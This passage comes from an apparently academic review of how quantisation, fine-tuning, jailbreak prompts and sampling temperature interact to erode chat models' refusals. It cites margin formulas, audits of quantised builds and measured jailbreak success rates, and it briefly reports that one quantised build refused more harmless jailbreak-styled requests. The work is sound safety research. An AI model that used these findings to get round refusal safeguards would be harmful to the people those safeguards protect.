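So far, we have assumed that quantisation lowers every margin by the same amount. It might instead shrink all margins towards zero, or raise some and lower others at random. Each possibility would lead to different interactions, and researchers disagree about which is most accurate.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, argue for shrinkage. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, they studied sixteen models and found that quantisation shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, and does so to different degrees for different kinds of decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests their idea on a small model built to make decisions in one pass, gives their formula as

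m′ ≈ c · m + b

where m is the margin before quantisation, m′ is the margin after it, and c is usually below 1.

Shrinkage alone does not change whether a model refuses, provided the model always chooses its likeliest reply. If b is zero, a positive margin stays positive however small it becomes. A negative offset b can turn a refusal into compliance. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, the quantised model refuses only when the original margin exceeds 0.5, so the ASR is the same as if quantisation had lowered every margin by 0.5. Shrinkage also produces the opposite of the pattern in the table above. A jailbreak prompt that lowers the original model's margin by 0.7 lowers the quantised model's by only 0.56, so the two changes interact on the margin, but if b is zero, quantisation has no effect on the ASR.

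Random scatter would have a more distinctive effect, moving every ASR towards 50%. Suppose quantisation adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that the total spread rises from 1 to about 1.41. An ASR of 2.3% then rises to 7.9%, but an ASR of 69.1% falls to 63.8%, because the noise moves some requests from slightly below zero to above it. A strong jailbreak prompt would therefore reverse the direction of quantisation's effect, giving a crossover interaction even if quantisation caused no special sensitivity to jailbreaks.

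Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the noise model on reward models, which score replies so that other software can choose between them. Here the margin, m, is the difference between two replies' scores. If quantisation adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, the preference reverses with probability Φ(−|m| / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For each of 30 pairings of a reward model with a 4-bit quantisation method, they estimated σ from half of a benchmark's comparisons and used the formula to predict reversals in the other half. The formula predicted too many reversals in every pairing. As it predicted, though, reversals were concentrated at small margins, with at least 88.9% of those in each pairing occurring at margins smaller than 2σ.

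In the same study, plain round-to-nearest quantisation did shrink the margins, but a formula with terms for shrinkage and offset predicted unseen reversals better in only 17 of the 30 pairings. When Shewale and colleagues tested chat models acting as judges, the noise formula sometimes predicted too few reversals instead. For Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would reverse, but 37.6% did.

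*Sirius-Tiamat* reports a third pattern for weight rounding. The fitted slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so there was almost no shrinkage. The offset fell from −0.02 at eight bits to −1.23 at three, and the noise around the line grew. The fit still predicted the share of reversed decisions to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. Accurate predictions alone don't establish the mechanism, because formulas that assume different mechanisms can give similar predictions.

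Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, come closest to measuring refusals themselves. In Kaya's summary, they compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise that has no preferred direction, and looked at the margin for the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model. This does not contradict the overprediction that Shewale and colleagues found, because they took σ from the score changes that quantisation actually caused, whereas a weight-noise model also has to predict how much errors in the weights change the output.

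All of these studies found that decisions with small margins are the most easily changed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same in 50 quantised models. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall bias score stayed the same. The switches can cancel out like this only if similar numbers of biased and unbiased answers have small margins. A model that refuses nearly every plain request has many more refusals to lose than to gain, so the same noise would raise its ASR.

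The direction of the shift remains hard to predict. The 4-bit format NF4 made one family of reward models easier to fool with persuasive wrong answers and another harder to fool. Kaya observed compliance with jailbreak prompts fall from 45.0% to 34.8% in a 4-bit chat model, whereas symmetric noise would have moved it towards 50%. Neither noise nor shrinkage alone explains the effect on refusal, so predicting a combined effect requires measuring the offset in the particular build.

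### The weight-space account

The threshold account takes the size of each shift as given. To see where the shifts come from, let W stand for all the original weights, D for the changes that fine-tuning makes to them and E for the rounding error. For one fixed prompt, the margin depends on the weights alone, and near W it is approximately

m(W + D + E) ≈ m(W) + g·D + g·E + ½ DᵀHD + ½ EᵀHE + DᵀHE

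The gradient g contains the rate at which the margin rises as each weight increases, and g·D is the sum of each rate multiplied by the corresponding weight change. The Hessian H describes how those rates change as the weights move. Only the last term contains both D and E. This cross term is the interaction contrast on the margin scale, so it is zero if moving the weights by D does not change the model's sensitivity to E.

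Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its margin is 2 − w − w². Fine-tuning adds 0.5 to w and lowers the margin from 2 to 1.25. Rounding alone adds 0.2 and lowers it from 2 to 1.76. Together they bring w to 0.7 and the margin to 0.81, which is 0.20 lower than the additive prediction of 1.01. This difference is the cross term, 0.5 × (−2) × 0.2 = −0.20, where −2 is the Hessian. The same rounding error lowers the margin more after fine-tuning because the weight has moved to a steeper part of the curve.

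Quantisation researchers use similar expansions for the loss, which is the average prediction error that training reduces. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) works with the first-order term, while Zheng, Qin and colleagues note that many methods keep the second-order term on the assumption that the first-order term is negligible. That assumption is reasonable for a loss that training has already driven close to a minimum, but it does not carry over to the refusal margin on a particular harmful prompt. Training did not bring that margin to a minimum or a maximum, so its gradient can be large. A method that limits changes in the loss may therefore fail to preserve refusal.

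The expansion treats the rounding error E as fixed, but quantising a fine-tuned model produces a new rounding error because the weights have changed. On the grid with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.42 is stored as 0.4. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 0.44, the stored value is still 0.4 and the update is lost. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.46, the stored value becomes 0.5, so an update of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.10.

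Quantisation erases some fine-tuning updates and enlarges others, but across many weights these errors tend to balance. Suppose that grid points are 0.1 apart, the original weights are evenly spread between them, and fine-tuning raises every weight in a large group by 0.02. After quantisation, about one weight in five moves by 0.1 to the next grid point and the rest stay put, so the average movement is still 0.02. An effect on refusal that depends on thousands of weights would mostly survive, but one that depends on a few could vanish or become five times as large. The same applies to unlearning, where small updates are meant to remove knowledge.

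Fine-tuning can change the stored value of a weight even when it leaves the weight itself unchanged. If the largest weight in the group grows from 0.8 to 0.88, the quantisation step grows from 0.1 to 0.11, and a weight that stayed at 0.42 is stored as 0.44 instead of 0.40.

Writing E′ for the rounding error of the fine-tuned model, the interaction contrast on the margin becomes

g·(E′ − E) + DᵀHE′ + ½ (E′ᵀHE′ − EᵀHE)

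The first term allows fine-tuning and quantisation to interact even if the margin is a linear function of the weights, because the rounding error depends on the fine-tuned weights. QLoRA differs because its rounding error is fixed before training starts, so training may be able to compensate for it.

A jailbreak prompt changes the margin function and its gradient. To first order, the prompt's interaction with quantisation is the rounding error E multiplied by the difference in gradients (jailbreak prompt minus plain request). A rounding error that is harmless on one prompt can therefore be harmful on another.

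*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that rounding disturbs the weights of randomly initialised and pretrained models about equally, but the pretrained models accumulate much less error in their internal states. In pretrained models, the changes made by each block of layers tend to counteract the error from earlier blocks, and the final error rose sharply when the researchers removed this effect. If fine-tuning disrupted the effect, quantisation would do more damage, which would be a true interaction inside the model. The comparison did not include fine-tuned models, so this remains a conjecture.

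Because almost any smooth function has an expansion of this kind, no experiment can refute the general form, but its narrower claims are easier to test. Kaya multiplied one model's real rounding error by factors from −1 to 2 and found that compliance changed almost in proportion, as it should if the first-order term dominates. For two changes, a researcher could scale both D and a fixed E. Halving both should cut the cross term to a quarter. If it does not, the expansion needs more than two terms. To test whether erased and enlarged updates cause the interaction, the researcher could add the original model's rounding error, unchanged, to the fine-tuned weights and compare the result with an ordinary quantised version of the fine-tuned model. If both show the same interaction, erased and enlarged updates cannot be its cause.

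### The shared-mechanism account

A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in such a list, and the projection onto it measures how strongly the pattern is present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) traces refusal to one such direction. If this is right, fine-tuning, quantisation and a jailbreak prompt might all weaken refusal by reducing the projection onto that direction.

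Two changes with the same target may not have cumulative effects. Suppose that either a fine-tuning run or a jailbreak prompt alone disables the refusal signal completely and raises the ASR from 5% to 40%. The ASR with both is still 40%, because the second change has nothing left to disable. Adding the two shifts, as in the threshold account, would give 87%. If neither change disables the signal fully, however, each leaves less of it for the other to overcome, and the result is similar to what the threshold account predicts.

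Kaya's measurements give the single-direction idea mixed support. In two chat models of about three billion parameters, real 4-bit rounding moved the projection in the direction that matched each model's change in behaviour, and reversing the sign of the rounding error moved it the other way. But the projection did not reliably predict which builds would change. Among 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 (p = 0.10). The default 4-bit build lowered the projection by 0.80 and became more likely to continue a harmful reply, but another 4-bit format lowered it by 0.61 without that effect. For Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was −0.54 (p = 0.047), yet the build whose behaviour changed most moved the projection opposite to the expected direction.

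The refusal direction seems to survive quantisation. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between refusal directions before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantisation, where 1 means identical. Any damage must then come from where the model's state lies along the direction, or from what later layers do with it. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, reports that deleting the direction also changes how models decide under uncertainty, so its role is not limited to refusal.

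Xu and colleagues suggest why such a signal might be fragile. Ordinary quality measures average over all activation dimensions, whereas refusal depends on a few. If those few carry a hundredth to a thousandth of the average energy per dimension, the same noise is 100 to 1,000 times larger relative to the signal. In their tests, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when quantised to four bits, while its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

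They also found that models differ in how far the refusal mechanism is spread out. Reducing the cache of one layer to three bits removed 68.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, doing this to any single layer removed at most 23.5% of refusals, but it removed more than 10% for each of 33 of the 48 layers. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* therefore treats the single-direction account and rival accounts with several directions as two ends of a spectrum, with a model's position depending on its post-training. Because fine-tuning is further post-training, it could change how vulnerable a model is to quantisation even without changing its measured refusal rate, though no experiment described here tests that.

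Another possible shared target is the opening of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. Once a model has started to refuse, for example with "I cannot", or started to comply, it will usually continue. A small change to the first token's probabilities, whether from fine-tuning, quantisation or the prompt, can therefore determine whether the model refuses.

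Kaya's two affected models gave conflicting results on this point. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B differed from the original on jailbreak prompts when it wrote the opening of its reply itself, but not significantly when the experiment supplied a compliant opening, as one would expect if rounding acted on the first tokens. In its main test, Qwen2.5-3B differed only after a compliant opening. Its rounding error must have affected something later in the reply, so "shallow" alignment cannot be the whole explanation, although the two tests also used different prompts.

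The third candidate is a region of weight space rather than a component. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact within a "safety basin" around the original weights. Two changes that are each harmless might therefore combine to move the weights out of the basin and cause safety to collapse. Whether they do depends on their directions. If the edge is at a distance of 1 and the changes have lengths of 0.7 and 0.6, their combined length is 1.3 when they point the same way but only 0.92 when they are at right angles. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to any given update, so rounding that behaved like random noise would add little to the distance.

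In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved along a "danger direction", the displacement that training on harmful data produces. While that drift grew from 0 to about 6, an automatic safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with a safety basin. It suggests that the same rounding error would do more harm late in fine-tuning than early, but they did not test this by quantising the model at different stages. A steadily falling margin would also produce slow damage followed by fast damage, so this result doesn't distinguish the basin account from the threshold account.

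If the basin has steep sides, flattening them should protect against several changes at once. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure steepness as the average rise in the safety-training loss after random noise in the weights:

Rob(θ) = average of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ)

Here θ is the set of weights, f is the loss, v is random noise and ρ sets the size of the noise. After normal safety training, they add a short stage that evaluates the loss at randomly disturbed weights and adjusts the model accordingly. They prove that one step of this stage reduces the expected gap if the loss is smooth, ordinary training has fully converged and the step is small enough. They report that a few steps also improve robustness in practice. The proof covers random noise, so it gives no guarantee against a rounding error or fine-tuning update that points in a harmful direction. This difference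 mattered in Kaya's tests, where random errors as large as the real one had an average effect close to zero.

Correlations between projections and behaviour cannot show whether the changes share a target. A more direct test would be to take the fine-tuned and quantised model, set its projection onto the refusal direction to the original model's value on each request, and measure all the rates again. If the interaction disappears, it works through the refusal direction. If the combination is still worse than the separate effects predict, the changes must interact somewhere else in the model.

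## Quantisation combined with jailbreak prompts or random sampling

Published audits disagree about how quantisation affects safety without a jailbreak prompt, which is the baseline needed to tell whether a prompt changes that effect. Chen and colleagues found that every method they tested weakened safety, and that post-training methods did the most harm. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit quantisation left the ASR unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety at full precision. Its ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

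Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantised variants and, according to Kaya, found no method that was consistently safest. The ranking changed with the model. At two bits, AQLM, a method that replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, kept LLaMA's safety intact, while Mistral lost more safety overall. At four bits, AWQ and QuIP# did more damage to LLaMA. The researchers' own set of test prompts, OpenSafetyMini, separated the methods more clearly than the existing XSafety set.

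### Refusals can fall while quality scores hold steady

Developers often check a compressed model's writing quality first and may skip the safety test if quality has held up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether this shortcut is safe. The study covers 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters: six reference versions, at full precision where possible, and 45 compressed builds. Kadadekar scored quality with automatic measures such as BERTScore, which compares a text's meaning with that of a reference text, and counted a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

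Nine builds met that definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. They were mostly AWQ and GPTQ builds:

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by a judge model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 (and the near miss) | 16.4 |
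| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the AWQ and GPTQ cases classed as "hidden dangers", scores on the study's main refusal measure fell by 12 to 68 points. Llama 3.2 1B lost the most, 68.2 points with GPTQ and 61.8 with AWQ, although its BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in both cases. No quality measure was a reliable sign of lost safety. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and the two measures in every pair moved together in some models but in opposite directions in others.

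Those rising quality scores should be read with caution, because Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a self-published report with the same figures, attributes them to degenerate, repetitive output. The two largest losses of refusal therefore probably came from damaged models whose output happened to score higher on an automatic measure. A person reading a few replies might have noticed the damage. That explanation does not account for Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 20.9 points of refusal with GPTQ and 22.7 with AWQ while its BERTScore barely changed.

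Refusal scoring is another source of doubt. Chimeraforge's *technical report 142* finds that phrase matching and a judge model differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. For Mistral the gap was 64 to 71 points at every GGUF level, several times the 11 to 16 points that its dangerous builds lost. Quantisation can change how a model phrases its refusals, which changes the gap, so it may not cancel out when two builds are compared. Switching judge models mattered less. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items, it agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten dangerous builds kept their classification.

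Kadadekar also checked 17 of the models for internal signs that could replace a safety test. Neither the uncertainty of the first token nor the model's calibration separated dangerous builds from safe ones, and the refusal direction stayed almost the same in every build. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in builds that stayed safe.

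A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. Safe models tend to decline in stock phrases, whereas the damaged builds opened their refusals in more varied ways and wrote longer ones. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four such changes:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The four features are the share of replies with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, the entropy (evenness of spread) of the openings, and the average length of a refusal. Each φ is the size of a feature's change from the reference model, rescaled so that the smallest change among the 45 builds is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with the loss of refusals. A build that scores 0.10 or more gets a full safety test.

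This rule caught all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45. With only ten cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 72%. The rate of distinct openings alone caught nine. Kadadekar also chose the cutoffs and weights using the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out gave the same result, but the other builds of that model remained in the data, so this did not test the rule on a new model. Because of the rescaling, one badly broken build would also stretch the range and lower the scores of all the others. Kadadekar therefore says that anyone using the index with other models or software must recalibrate it.

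### Thresholds for the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues found equally large differences between models when they compressed only the key-value cache. They tested eleven models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at six bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at four. Mistral-7B began to fail at four bits, while Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-9B did not fail until two, where Llama lost 58.1% of its refusals. Larger models tolerated more compression before failing, and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at two bits.

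The damage depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues stored the cache as evenly spaced 8-bit values, but 30.3% when they used a standard 8-bit floating-point format in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to record the scale of each number, which leaves fewer for its exact value.

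Xu and colleagues trace the different thresholds to how each model's activations are arranged. In the simplest scheme, one scale serves a whole layer, so the channel (activation dimension) with the widest range sets the step for all the others. If that range is 10, four bits divide it into 15 steps of about 0.67, and a channel that carries the refusal signal within a range of 0.5 fits inside a single step. With its own scale, the same channel would have steps of 0.033. To measure how much a separate scale helps, the researchers compare the share of refusals lost under each scheme in the model's most sensitive layer:

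Per-Channel Reduction = 1 − (share lost with separate scales / share lost with one scale)

Separate scales restore the refusals when the value is near 1. When it is near 0, the refusal signal is in the wide channels, where a finer scale cannot help, so the remedy is to keep the critical layer at full precision. This measure correctly predicted the remedy for all nine main models and one further model, and the remedies restored up to 97% of lost refusals.

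The share of refusals lost, however, does not count replies that change from compliance to refusal. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests. If quantisation turns 45 refusals into compliance and 45 compliant replies into refusals, the share lost is 5% although the ASR is unchanged. Such balanced changes could account for a loss of a few per cent but not one of 90%.

### Measuring a shift against an 8-bit copy

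Kaya designed an experiment to separate a real shift from this kind of background change. It used three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and gave each 4-bit build the same prompts as its original. An 8-bit build of each model served as a null comparison, because 8-bit quantisation should not change the safety rate. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them. All models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so an unchanged model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time.

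A changed reply is weak evidence that quantisation has changed a model's overall safety. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet 65% to 93% of their replies differed in wording. The judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies shifted by at most 1.2 percentage points. At four bits, roughly twice as many verdicts changed, so the effect on that share depends on whether the changes still cancelled out.

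Kaya looked for a net shift in two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continued. In the "free start", it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and wrote the whole reply itself. Kaya had first noticed the free-start effect on 200 other WildJailbreak prompts and used the 400 as a fresh test.

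| 4-bit build minus original (points) | Free start with jailbreak prompts | Forced start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

In the main tests, only Qwen2.5-3B's 6.2-point rise in compliance and Llama-3.2-3B's 10.3-point fall were significant. The original Llama complied with 54 jailbreak prompts that the 4-bit build did not, while the reverse happened on only 13, an imbalance that is very unlikely by chance (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). The 8-bit Llama build complied 1.3 points less than the original, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

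The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is much less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 using the judge model. Much of the difference came from replies cut off at the 128-token limit just after the model had begun to comply, which Kaya counted as harmful but the judge often did not. The jailbreak setting had no human labels, though a second judge model, Llama Guard, also showed a drop for Llama (7.2 points).

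The 4-bit build of Llama became more reluctant to answer jailbreak-style prompts, whether or not the request was harmful, so its lower compliance may not mean that quantisation made it safer. Kaya checked how often it refused harmless requests. It refused plainly worded ones about as often as before, but its refusal rate on those written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. The jailbreak-style check was exploratory, with p = 0.017 before any correction for multiple tests.

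### Other errors of the same size

Kaya built models with artificial errors to test whether any disturbance as large as the rounding error, E, would have the same effect. One subtracted E instead of adding it. Three shuffled the values of E within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise of equal size. One added half of E, and another added twice E. The table gives the resulting shifts for the two models and settings with a significant result.

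| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| E with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half of E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| E (the 4-bit build) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Range of those six | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

Reversing E reversed the estimated shift in compliance, and larger multiples of E produced larger shifts. If any disturbance to the weights simply made these models more compliant, or simply less, all the errors would have shifted compliance in the same direction. Half of E was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed how well it predicted text, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the drop.

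The table gives less support to the claim that rounding errors change compliance more than random ones do. One random error raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled error lowered it by 7.3, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The real rounding error had the largest effect of the seven in both models, but a random draw would also rank first one time in seven for each model. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of the six artificial errors, so they understate this uncertainty. The experiment does show that the direction of the shift depends on the particular error and not on the model as a whole.

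Each quantisation method produces its own error, which helps to explain why audits disagree. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). The Q4_K_M builds shifted neither model significantly, and they had also changed little in Kadadekar's audit. Even builds that share a model and a method can differ. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 20.9 points lower than its reference model, while Kaya's had a 5.2-point lower rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts. Differences in the calibration text, the test prompts or the scoring could each explain the contradiction.

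### Whether the prompt changes the effect

The effect of quantisation on refusals may depend on the prompt. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ordinary tasks, reports that a quantised model's errors vary by task because each task sends different signals through the same rounded weights. Later layers can amplify or dampen those errors. If refusals behave the same way, this would support the earlier prediction that a rounding error can be harmless on a plain request but harmful on a jailbreak prompt.

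Qwen2.5-3B shifted in only one of Kaya's two settings and Llama only in the other, which may suggest something like this. Showing that the effects differ requires a test of the difference, not just a significant result in one setting and a non-significant result in the other. The settings also used different requests, so even a real difference could come from the requests, the wording or the supplied opening.

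To separate these, Kaya ran the 400 jailbreak prompts again with a compliant opening to the reply, "Sure, here is". Llama's shift shrank from −10.3 points to −1.3. Kaya does not report a test of this difference, but treating the two published intervals as independent puts it at 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15. This is fair evidence that quantisation interacts with the opening of the reply, but the size of the interaction is hard to interpret because the supplied opening also raised the original model's compliance. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on these prompts with or without the opening, so its forced-start result may also depend on the kind of request.

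In Qwen2.5-3B's other results, supplying an opening strengthens the effect of quantisation when measured in percentage points but weakens it when measured by odds ratios. On the same 562 harmful requests with no opening supplied, quantisation raised the model's rate of harmful replies from 1.6% to 4.3%, a small increase that remained significant after correction. Quantisation added 2.7 points without an opening, 6.8 after two supplied tokens and 6.2 after eight, while the corresponding odds ratios were about 2.8, 1.7 and 1.5.

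None of this compares quantisation's effect on jailbreak prompts with its effect on plain requests, which is the interaction that matters most to somebody deploying a quantised model. Llama's figures allow a rough comparison. On plain harmful requests with no opening supplied, 4-bit quantisation lowered its harmful replies from 6.4% to 4.4%, and on jailbreak prompts it lowered compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. The drop was about 8 percentage points larger for jailbreak prompts, but there is almost no interaction on the odds scale, where quantisation multiplied the odds by 0.67 for plain requests and by 0.65 for jailbreak prompts. The drop in points may be larger for jailbreak prompts only because many more of them succeeded before quantisation.

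The most direct test used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful questions with a basic wording and several disguised rewrites. Because the underlying questions are the same, subtracting quantisation's effect on the basic wording from its effect on the rewrites gives the interaction contrast.

Kaya calculated the interaction for two 4-bit formats of each model. The six estimates ranged from −2.3 to +5.0 points. All six 95% intervals include zero, but they are wide. The interval for Llama's default 4-bit build runs from −5.6 to +7.9 points, so the test rules out a very large interaction but not a smaller one that would still matter in practice.

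The results for harmless requests are a stronger hint that style matters. Quantisation raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by 1.2 points on plainly worded harmless requests but lowered it by 8.6 points on jailbreak-styled ones. For Llama, it lowered the rate by 0.4 points on plain requests and raised it by 5.7 points on jailbreak-styled ones. The estimated effect reverses direction between styles in both models, which would be a crossover interaction. However, the plain and jailbreak-styled requests came from different collections, and Kaya had not planned the comparison.

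Xu and colleagues also tested adversarial conversations that build up over several turns. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in these conversations and Mistral-7B lost none. The researchers say this amplifies the pattern in their single-prompt tests, where the losses were 90.3% and 15.2%. However, the gap between the models is about the same, and both lost a smaller share of their refusals. The comparison is also uneven because the measure counts only requests that the full-precision model refused. It therefore excludes conversations that already defeat the original model, even if quantisation would have made them even more effective.

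### Sampling temperature

Most deployed models do not use greedy decoding. They choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, then at temperature T

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers all tokens. A temperature of zero stands for greedy decoding, and higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. Temperature is not a jailbreak. It leaves both the prompt and the weights alone, so a study of quantisation and temperature does not show how quantisation combines with jailbreak prompts.

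Sampling could reveal damage that greedy decoding hides. Suppose that the first token settles whether a model refuses, and that the model refuses a particular request with probability 80% at a temperature of 1. If quantisation shrinks the gap between the logits for refusing and complying by a fifth, the model still always refuses under greedy decoding (temperature zero), but under sampling its chance of complying rises from 20% to about 25%. For a request that the model would usually answer, the same shrinkage makes refusal more likely, so the average effect depends on the mix of requests.

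Prasad and Pal tested this combination on nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report that six judge models scored about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations, roughly 2,000 per configuration. The 8-bit and 4-bit builds used different quantisation methods, so a difference between them could come from the method rather than the number of bits.

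They summarise the joint effect in a Compound Degradation Index, which ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Their abstract gives no formula, but it describes the values as largely "sub-additive", which implies a comparison with the sum of the separate effects. If the index is the ordinary interaction contrast in ASR, the joint effect ranged from 19.5 percentage points below that sum to 4.5 points above it. If the index divides by a baseline or combines several weighted measures, these values are not percentage points.

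The highest value could easily be chance. If the 2,000 replies per configuration are independent and the ASR is near 20%, each contrast has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The largest of the 90 contrasts would then often exceed 4 points even if no interaction existed. A value of −19.5 points is far too large to be chance, but it does not necessarily mean that temperature protects a quantised model. If quantisation and temperature each make the same borderline requests succeed, the additive prediction counts those requests twice and is therefore too high.

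Averages can also hide how unstable individual results become. In the most vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of changed decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average ASR changed only modestly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four full-sized chat models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced both refusals and compliance. These figures depend heavily on the number of runs, as the ASR does on the number of attempts, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

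The effect of temperature on average harmfulness also differs between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaging over five random seeds. The higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

Kaya tested whether quantisation adds to this instability by sampling replies to the forced-start requests at a temperature of 0.7. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%, so in that setting the 4-bit build behaved much like another sample from the original. Across three runs of each Qwen2.5-3B build, however, verdicts on the same prompt varied more after quantisation, with the average variance rising from 0.075 to 0.103. Some of that increase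 may come from the higher rate of harmful replies, since verdicts can vary little on a request that almost never succeeds.

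## Fine-tuning combined with jailbreak prompts

Fine-tuning might raise harmful compliance equally on plain and jailbreak prompts, or it might change the gap between them. For a full-precision model, the interaction contrast is

(p101 − p100) − (p001 − p000)

The first bracket is what a jailbreak prompt adds to the fine-tuned model's ASR, and the second is what it adds to the original's.

The first widely cited results come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), which tested only plain requests. Training on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, raised the share of replies with the highest harm score from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on 100 harmful examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%, respectively. Neither experiment included the matching jailbreak prompts needed to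 measure p001 and p101, so the contrast cannot be calculated.

### A hundred harmless examples

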